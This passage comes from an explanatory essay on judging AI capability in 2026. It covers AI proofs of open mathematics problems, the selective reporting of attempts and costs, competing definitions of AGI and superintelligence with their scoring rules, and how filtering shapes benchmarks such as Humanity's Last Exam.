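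In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra brought its total to five of the 68. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but it solved each of two others in only one of three attempts. All 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining problems failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes AI breakthroughs in mathematics as "real but still fairly uncommon".

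The 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

Epoch AI announced the list and the first results together, on 1 September, so outsiders have to trust that Bloom chose the problems first. The list was already public before the later results. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A company could have aimed its model at the list, but this matters less than it would with an exam. Nobody can train a model on answers that don't exist yet, so preparing for an open problem mostly means doing research on it.

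### Famous problems announced once solved

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

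Two more results followed within two weeks. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. VP versus VNP is a question from the late 1970s about whether some quantities take vastly more additions and multiplications to compute than others that look similar. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude found a counterexample.

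A proof by itself shows that the theorem is true and that some process involving the model found an argument for it at least once. A Lean check makes the theorem's truth close to certain, though people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. They don't show how often it can, at what price, or how much of the work people did.

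### Attempts, computing and human help

Tao complains that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing used and the human guidance. For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, presented ten solved problems. It estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, but gave no figure for problems the model had failed to solve. The programmer Simon Willison noticed the omission the same day (Willison, 2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. The article called for a list of open problems, chosen in advance, on which every failure counts. Epoch AI published such a list a month later.

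OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it released 722 papers on 372 problems and said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234, or 6% of the problems tried.

| Set of problems | Tried | Solved | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second batch | 10 | 7, by at least one of four systems | Tens to hundreds of dollars per problem |
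| 68 Erdős conjectures, Astra's benchmark run | 68 | 2 | About $20,000 in total |
| The same, all attempts by Epoch AI | 68 | 5 | Over $220,000 in total |
| OpenAI, August | Undisclosed | 10 | About $2,000, successes only |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | About 234 fully | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |

Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each full solution cost as much as 17 attempts, or roughly $1,700 to $17,000, which is still cheap for a mathematical result that people wanted.

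Unreported failures matter for a different reason here than in the earlier calculation with 20 exams. A system without general ability may well pass one exam in 20 by luck, but no system would prove the Riemann hypothesis that way, and a thousand failures on other problems would not make the proof less valid. The failures matter because they help predict how the model will do on the next problem. Ten solutions would suggest that a model can solve half of such problems if it attempted 20, but only one in 400 if it attempted 4,000.

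How impressive a solved problem is also depends on how many people had tried it. Some problems are open only because few people have worked on them, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even famous ones may be solvable by a small change to existing methods that everybody missed. Suppose that 5% of a collection of 4,000 problems have an easy, overlooked solution. A system with broad knowledge and no originality could solve those 200 by trying known methods on every problem, and the total would make it look brilliant. This is a good reason to give more weight to a few solved problems that many experts had attempted than to a large total.

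Some problems listed as open have already been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, said that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had instead found ten existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

Human help is harder to measure. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the search, starting with an easier case and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He also says that a key suggestion near the end came from Claude. The proof is therefore evidence of what a specialist and a model can do together. Most of the October results seem to have needed less help, since OpenAI says a single agent produced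 almost all of them from a single prompt, but it published the prompts for only ten.

People's ideas can also reach a model indirectly. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and the company announced the result on 8 September. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had published related results with Alpöge the day before. He had also used unpublished drafts in OpenAI's coding tool, and he suspected that the company's model had seen them. *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, reports that OpenAI denied this but conceded that it couldn't completely rule out that user data had played an indirect role in training. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is just as valid, but it is weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

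### Why these results are still strong evidence

Mathematicians recognised these problems as hard long before any machine solved them. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof since 2000, so its importance was established before Anthropic solved it.

The Clay prizes also provide a list of problems fixed in advance. The institute named seven, and six were still open at the start of 2026. Between September and November, AI systems helped settle two of the six, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. No AI company chose the list, and anyone can count the problems that remain.

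Open problems also avoid two weaknesses of exams. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, even if its training data included many of the ideas the proof draws on. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would also have outdone every human mathematician on that problem, which no exam score can show. For part of mathematics, solutions to open problems therefore allow the comparison with the best people that Bostrom's definition requires.

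The results have also changed some experts' minds. In an interview published in December 2025, Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026 he reported that the leading models surpassed him on some tasks, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician's account of the field, says that OpenAI's October release shocked even the most adamant sceptics.

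Recognising a problem as hard is different from stating in advance what its solution would show about a machine. The Clay Institute chose its problems to encourage mathematics, not to define superintelligence. In 2026 the mathematician Peter Sarnak came closer to a criterion for machines with what he called the AlphaZero Test, in which a theorem prover would have to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without any outside data or theory. Mathematicians proved that conjecture decades ago with a great deal of advanced theory, so the test would show whether a machine can invent what it needs. Withholding the theory also addresses a concern about the other results, that a model may mostly be recombining what people have written.

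### Whether solving a problem shows understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They say that "the push by AI companies to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark" harms mathematics. They accept that models now solve major open problems (Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*), but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

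The view behind the declaration is much older than the Navier–Stokes announcement, although the declaration came three days after it and could look like an attempt to demote a test that machines had just passed. Tao quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who argued in 1994 that mathematicians succeed by helping people understand the subject better, not by producing a certain number of theorems. The medallists were also mainly concerned about what the race does to mathematics, and took no position on whether machines are intelligent.

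When a person solved a famous mathematics problem, they had usually found a new method that others could learn and use elsewhere, so mathematicians could treat the solution as a sign of deeper understanding. Tao argues that solutions may no longer be a reliable sign of this once companies optimise heavily for solutions alone. He cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

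The Riemann proof may be an example of a result that is hard to learn from. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Other results have been easier to learn from. The invariant subspace paper is five pages, and the disproof from May has already led to several new papers by human mathematicians. While trying to understand Astra's answer to Erdős's 1931 question, Bloom found a more natural way to express it.

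A proof's unreadability is better evidence of what people gained from it than of what the model can do. A mind far beyond ours might well produce arguments we couldn't follow, so it would be odd to count our difficulty as evidence against superintelligence. People also accept some human proofs that no individual has fully absorbed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and thousands of pages. However, a good mathematician can usually explain which step in a proof was difficult and why. Tao finds that current models often explain trivial steps at length and the most interesting ones too briefly.

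Mathematicians disagree about the proxy argument. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that many mathematicians, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. On his view, solving problems is a large part of the purpose of mathematics.

### A field with checkable answers

Mathematics may also be unusually suited to machines because a computer can check a finished proof. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the proof checker Lean can identify it. A thousand essays on how to end a war would be much less useful, even if one were right, because no program could identify the right one. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used thousands of agents and about 130 billion tokens (the pieces of text that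 a model reads and writes), so a large search can evidently contribute to these successes.

A proof checker could also help train a model by identifying which of its proofs are correct. A model might therefore become far better than people at mathematics while improving much more slowly at work that nobody can grade automatically.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a superintelligence would have a 0.9 probability of proving the Riemann hypothesis within a year, a system that is superhuman only at mathematics would have a 0.6 probability, and a system no better than a good mathematician would have a 0.001 probability. A proof would multiply the odds of superintelligence relative to the third possibility by 900, but relative to the second by only 1.5. It would therefore be strong evidence that the system is better than a good mathematician, but weak evidence that its ability extends beyond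 mathematics.

Enthusiasts can fairly reply that Claude and Astra, unlike chess programs, also write software and hold conversations. Gowers leads a group that tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people prove them, and he concedes that language models now succeed without any of the group's insights. Their success makes it more plausible that similar methods will work in other fields, but it doesn't show that they already have. In the launch results OpenAI published for Astra, the model that nearly completed Tier 4 came last among those listed on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of academic questions.

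Problem-solving is also only part of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds discovering the right statements much harder than proving them. In all the tests described here, the questions came from people or existing lists. If a model regularly posed new questions that mathematicians chose to spend years on, that would be evidence of a different ability, but no proof checker could grade the questions.

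## Definitions of AGI and superintelligence written as tests

Whether the systems that proved these theorems are generally intelligent also depends on what "general" means. Several groups have tried to write definitions precise enough to use as tests. Nearly all of these definitions leave a choice open, such as what share of tasks a system must master or how to average its scores, and that choice often determines whether a system passes.

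A definition can be more or less useful, but it can't be right or wrong in the way a theorem can. Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) takes this view from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who studied how scientists replace vague everyday terms with exact ones. Carnap judged a replacement by its similarity to the old usage, exactness, simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning how many useful general statements it allows. Chen imagines someone defining intelligence as the time needed to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has almost nothing to do with what people mean by the word. Zoologists made a better replacement when they narrowed the everyday word "fish", which once covered whales, after learning more about animals. Revising a definition because of new discoveries can therefore be sound, as long as the aim isn't to include or exclude a particular case.

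### Levels of AGI

The Google DeepMind paper *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out one of the best-known scales, called Levels of AGI. The scale rates a system by its performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and by its generality, meaning the range of tasks it does that well.

| Level | Performance | Narrow system at this level | General system at this level |
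|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None in 2023; this would be superintelligence |

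"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question. This restriction matters for specialised work. Almost any language model translates Finnish better than the median adult, who knows no Finnish, but beating the median Finnish translator is much harder.

Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches what most people have meant by AGI. They place the threshold from OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional. Two people who use these different thresholds can therefore agree about what a model can do and disagree about whether it is AGI.

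To reach a level, a general system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say what share is enough. They expect the share to be very high, though probably below 100%, since people aren't consistent across all tasks either. A model that matches the median skilled adult on 80% of an agreed list of tasks would be a Competent AGI if the pass mark were 75%, but only an Emerging AGI if it were 90%. Anyone who sets the pass mark after seeing the model's score is therefore also deciding which level it reaches.

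They left this open because they wanted many organisations and disciplines to help build the benchmark, and testers to keep adding new tasks. New tasks make it harder to train a model for the test, but they also prevent anyone from fixing the whole criterion in advance. Setting the pass mark and the rules for adding tasks before anyone tests a model would partly solve this.

The scale's rating of AI as Emerging dates from September 2023 and covers ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, though people sometimes quote it as if it covered today's models. The paper's 2025 update mainly renamed a level (Exceptional was once "Virtuoso") and kept the old rating, so it is no evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026, correctly observes that even the update puts AI at Emerging and not at Competent. His other reasons for denying that AGI had arrived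 were better, because they concerned the models of the time. For example, he thought they were worse than almost all people at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days.

Another weakness is that the scale has only two settings for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several levels instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, there are five, based on how broad a range of tasks a system has mastered. A graded scale suits present models better, since they are not narrow but their abilities vary widely from task to task.

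### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a test that someone could run. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive breadth and depth of a well-educated adult. Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus are among the paper's 33 authors, and Forrester accused Marcus of abandoning this definition for his harder list of ten tasks.

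"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built over a century by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 in total counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
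| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability has parts that are scored separately. Long-term memory storage, for instance, includes remembering the name of someone the system met yesterday and the shopping list it heard earlier in the day. The paper describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so a grader can use the best tests available at the time. This gives some protection against contamination and saturation, but the paper accepts that different graders may reach different totals.

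Hendrycks and colleagues stated their criterion before any of the 2026 models came out, so it would be a good one to apply to them. But in August 2026 the project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but strongly doubted that it would reach full marks. Astra would probably earn at least one point that GPT-5 missed, the one for working out an unstated rule from feedback on its own attempts. The ARC-AGI-3 games demand much the same skill, and Astra needed fewer moves in them than people did.

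Memory storage is worth ten points, and the score may depend on the harness. Suppose that a model writes the shopping list to a file, reads the file the next day and answers correctly. Morris and colleagues would presumably give it full credit, because their first principle is to judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. Hendrycks and colleagues would object that this is a "capability contortion", their term for using a very long prompt or a search tool to cover for missing memory. They argue that such workarounds are expensive and break down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. That objection is partly a prediction, so it can be tested. If a model with a file of notes worked as well after three months in a job as a person who had learned on the job, it would be hard to say what difference the missing memory made.

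The total also depends on which abilities are listed. Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten abilities, but they leave out speed and suggest measuring it separately. Without speed, GPT-5's average over the other nine abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' list is 60%. Burnell and colleagues also list social cognition and metacognition separately, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several abilities.

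A score of 100% is a higher bar than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents mastery of every tested ability, which is more than a college degree implies. A deaf professor could score at most about 90%. A total somewhat below 100% is therefore only weak evidence against general intelligence, as is a colour-blind person's trouble with some puzzles.

### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

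Suppose a system scores 100 on nine of the ten abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its overall score is 90 under the arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, and 0 under the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. High scores elsewhere can make up for a zero on any ability under the arithmetic mean, but not under the geometric mean.

Hendrycks and colleagues saw the problem. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the total. He starts from the generalised mean of *n* scores:

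M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The number *p* controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses even more, and as *p* approaches negative infinity the result approaches the lowest single score. For the invented system with *p* = 0.5, each score of 100 has a square root of 10, so the nine square roots add up to 90. Dividing by ten gives 9, and squaring that gives 81.

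Fourati's combined score is the average of M(p) as *p* runs from −1 to 1. He worked from a slightly higher total for GPT-5, 58%.

| Rule | Nine scores of 100 and one of 0 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 90 | 27 | 58 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 81 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's combined score | 36 | 7 | 24 |

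GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 even though one of its ten scores is 0, because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number. Without that replacement, a single zero would make the mean 0. Making the number a thousand times smaller would halve the mean to 8. The invented system's scores in the table use a true zero.

The stricter rules are also very sensitive to changes near the bottom of the scale. If the invented system's worst score rises from 0 to 1, its arithmetic mean rises from 90 to 90.1, while its geometric mean rises from 0 to 63. Fourati simulated a similar change by raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30. On the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, that would raise the arithmetic mean from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from 0 to 54. A company that added a crude memory could therefore announce either modest progress or a sudden breakthrough, depending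 on which mean it used. The averaging rule is adjustable, like the pass mark and the harness, so anyone who chooses it after seeing the scores can influence how large the gain appears.

A decent argument for strictness is that human abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in memory or reasoning usually limits everything else a person does. But the deaf professor is an even bigger problem for Fourati's rule, because a single zero brings the geometric mean to 0 and keeps the combined score below 50, however high the other nine scores are.

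The result also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 got 60% for auditory processing because it recognises speech well, but it scored zero on rhythm and musical judgement. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within each ability, its auditory processing score falls almost to zero. The same method would give a similarly low score to a person who understands speech well but has no sense of rhythm or music.

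Fourati supports the combined score by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its ARC-AGI-2 results of about 10% to 18%, depending on the version. This is weak support because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human ability are different quantities, and a benchmark on which GPT-5 scored 58% would have supported the arithmetic mean equally well. Astra's later 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't show that its abilities are balanced either.

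*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each family of abilities and requires a system to clear every one. It scores a system on each family by its worst result among the sets of tests in that family, and does not average across abilities. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, but this fits the usual meaning of AGI better than a total does, because the natural evidence that a system matches people in every ability is ten comparisons with people, some of which an average would hide.

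### Tests proposed for superintelligence

Definitions of superintelligence differ on whom a machine must outperform and by how much. Morris and colleagues require it to outperform every human on a wide range of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require it to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains, but they give no scoring rule. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it intuitively as more capable than large organisations of people. Shane Legg is an author of both this paper and the one by Morris and colleagues, which are both from Google DeepMind. A system slightly better than the leading expert in every field would be superintelligent by the first standard but might fall short of the other two.

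AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to specify how far a superintelligence must surpass humans. In its definition, which Todd relays, a superintelligence leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional on nearly every cognitive task. This is easy to apply in chess, because a gap in ratings corresponds to an expected share of points won. If the median professional is rated 2,400 and the champion 2,800, the threshold is 3,600. Nobody has a comparable scale for diplomacy or biology, and Brock's objection that intelligence may not come in amounts applies fully there.

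King's College London's press release *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes SuperARC, a benchmark that a team led by Hector Zenil designed to avoid human standards. It treats intelligence as the ability to compress information. Data that follow a rule can be written as a short program. For example, a system given the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 could answer with a program that prints those five numbers, or with one that prints the squares in order. The two programs are about equally long for five numbers, but the second is far shorter for a million. The second program also predicts that the next number is 36, and this link between compression and prediction is the theoretical basis of the test.

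The language models that Zenil's team tested mostly gave the first kind of answer, repeating the data. Some newer versions did worse than older ones. The team concluded in April 2025 that the leading models were far from AGI or superintelligence, but this is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

The press release quotes only supporters, including Marcus, but there are reasons for caution. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can find the shortest program for every sequence, so any such test has to rely on approximations, and a different approximation could rank systems differently. The team also promotes its own method, which combines symbolic rules with machine learning, as the way forward. That doesn't make the test wrong, but it is a good reason for others to run it. The test also drops human standards, but superintelligence in Bostrom's sense means being far better than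 people, so a score can't show it until somebody measures people on the same tasks. Finally, a specialised compression program might do very well while being unable to do anything else, which would make the false-pass rate high.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test of originality. According to an October 2026 report in the Free Press Journal, the test is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists already had many of the ingredients in 1911, including special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. As in Sarnak's AlphaZero Test, the examiners know the answer and withhold it, so they can recognise a correct theory.

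That knowledge can also bias the test. If the system proposes 1,000 theories and the examiners pick out the one that looks like Einstein's, they have done part of the system's work for it. The system should have to choose one theory and derive its predictions before anyone compares it with Einstein's. The examiners would also need to check the training data carefully, since a modern editor's footnote in an old physics book could reveal the idea.

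A pass would be impressive evidence of scientific originality, but only in one field. A failure would mean much less. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed, so the test is far too hard to be a minimum standard for human-level intelligence. A system might also fail because much less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from.

### A definition in a contract

Companies that sign a contract about AGI have to settle on a definition, while researchers can leave it open for years. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that anyone judging a definition of AGI should ask who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may change it. He also tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of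 definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on levels of capability, human psychology or efficient learning (such as Chollet's), and the result was unclear under economic definitions. He did all the scoring himself, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the overall pattern matters more than the individual results.

The best-known financial definition of AGI is attributed to OpenAI and Microsoft. According to a 2024 TechCrunch report cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, the two companies had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. This definition makes sense as a contract term. Microsoft's original licence covered only technology short of AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain if AGI was declared early, and Microsoft if it was declared late. They needed a test that neither could easily dispute, and accountants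 can audit profits.

Making $100 billion is a poor test of whether a system is intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A general system could also fail the test. If five companies had equally general systems, competition might keep prices so low that none of them ever made $100 billion. The test depends on sales as well as ability, which Morris and colleagues advise against because laws or public distrust can keep a capable system off the market. The same system could therefore fail the test at launch and pass it some years later without having changed.

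In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, so a personal opinion like Brockman's would not have been enough. A panel is clearly better than letting a company with a stake in the result certify itself, but it still needs a criterion. Experts who used the charter and experts who used the ten abilities could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. If a panel chose between them only after a declaration, it would already know which model it was judging and how much money depended on the answer. It could avoid this by publishing its criterion, pass mark and harness before any declaration.

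### "Super Intelligence" in American law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the new term applies to reports, websites, letters and other official documents, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old one.

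In the order, the new term includes everything that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue goals set by people. Film recommendation programs and many spam filters fit this description. As a test of superintelligence, the definition has a false-pass rate of 1 for systems already defined as AI, so meeting it doesn't change the odds that such a system is superintelligent.

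The order also directs the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of the new term within 60 days. The deadline passed on 28 November, and it is unclear whether he delivered a proposal. Congress would have to pass any proposal before it changed a statute. If the definition sets a threshold of ability, the drafters will have written it after the government announced the era of super intelligence, and they may find it awkward to choose a threshold that no existing system meets.

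The new vocabulary is spreading anyway. Wiley reports that NIST is updating its communications to include it, and some companies adopted it in their earnings statements in October. Because of the change of name, officials and executives would have mentioned superintelligence much more often in the autumn of 2026 even if no model had improved. The increase in mentions is therefore not evidence of capability, though it can easily be mistaken for it.

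## Who builds the benchmarks, and how scores are selected

Even a criterion fixed in advance depends on a test that somebody has to write and pay for. The people who build tests decide which questions to keep, and the people who announce models decide which results to publish. Both choices can change a score even when the model's abilities stay the same.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024 leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that had once been hard for AI models. According to the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, Elon Musk told Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that such tests were too easy, which inspired Hendrycks to create a harder one. The Center built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. The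 best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

The public exam has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, and 41% of them are mathematics. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. The organisers also keep a private set of questions to check whether a model has merely adapted to the public ones.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that question writers had to test each question against current models before submitting it. If the question had a short exact answer, every model on a panel that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model could be right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about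 13,000 questions passed this test. Human reviewers then narrowed these down to the final sets.

| Date | Model | Score | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | Original |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | Original |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | Original |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | Original |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | HLE-Diamond, a revised version |

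The February score comes from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the mid-2026 score from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the October score from the same company's announcement of its new index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The organisers had forecast the pace quite well. In January 2025, Phan, Gatti and colleagues wrote in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of that year.

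The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam wrote in their Nature paper that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". They had already said this when Live Science ran a headline suggesting that acing the exam might point to the first signs of AGI. Anyone who now cites the exam as the mark of AGI is using a criterion that the organisers rejected before most of the high scores came in, although the name they chose for the exam makes that mistake easier.

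### Keeping only the questions that models failed

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering any question in a pool of 1,000 correctly on each attempt. On its first run it gets about 300 right. The examiners throw those questions out and keep the 700 it failed, so its recorded score on the finished exam is 0%. If they run the same model again on those 700 questions, it will get about 210 right, or 30%. The model hasn't improved; its first score was zero only because the examiners had removed every question it happened to get right.

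The rebound is smaller when a model's successes are consistent. If it always answers the same 300 questions correctly and never the other 700, a rerun on those 700 gives 0% again. Real models fall in between. The models that had served as the filter scored between 2.7% and 8.0% when Phan and colleagues reran them. The organisers attribute these scores to chance in how models produce answers, and they warn that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

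A model that wasn't used in the filtering has no rebound, because nobody discarded the questions it had answered correctly by luck. Its score can still look too good compared with those of older models. Suppose models A and B can each reliably answer 300 of the 1,000 questions, with 150 in common. If the examiners remove the 300 that A can answer, A scores 0% on the remaining 700 and B scores 150 ÷ 700, or 21%. If B came out a year after A, this would look like a year's progress, although the two models are equally good on the full pool. If the examiners had filtered against B instead, A would lead by the same margin.

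Filtering also exaggerates real progress. If a new version of A keeps its 300 right answers and adds another 200, its score rises 20 points on the full pool (from 30% to 50%) but 29 points on the filtered exam (from 0% to 29%).

For Humanity's Last Exam, these effects seem to have been fairly small. Phan and colleagues also tested models that were not used in the filter. These scored between 3.0% and 13.4%, and some of their advantage over the filter models probably came from ability. Filtering may therefore explain the first several points of the rise since early 2025, but not an increase from 8% to over 50%. A leak could explain more of that increase. The organisers list later models separately because the developers of those models had access to the public questions.

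A filtered exam is fairer for comparing two later models with each other than for comparing either one with the models used to filter it. But a successor to one of those models may have inherited some of its mistakes, which would put it at a disadvantage.

Filtering also makes models look more overconfident than they are. The organisers asked each model how confident it was in each answer and measured how far its confidence differed from its accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it says it is 60% confident. If the organisers keep only the questions it got wrong, it will appear 60% confident and always wrong. The four filter models in the Nature paper's results had calibration errors of 83% to 89%, and selection probably accounts for part of this. GPT-5, which wasn't in the filter, still had an error of 50%, so the overconfidence was real but perhaps less extreme than the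 filter models' results suggest.

To make a harder physics benchmark, CritPt v2, Artificial Analysis started with 70 research-level questions and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Luck plays little part in such consistent results, so this filter should cause hardly any rebound. It still changes the headline score. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40 questions, but would score about 84% on all 70 if it also solved the other 30.

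### Wrong answers that survive the filter

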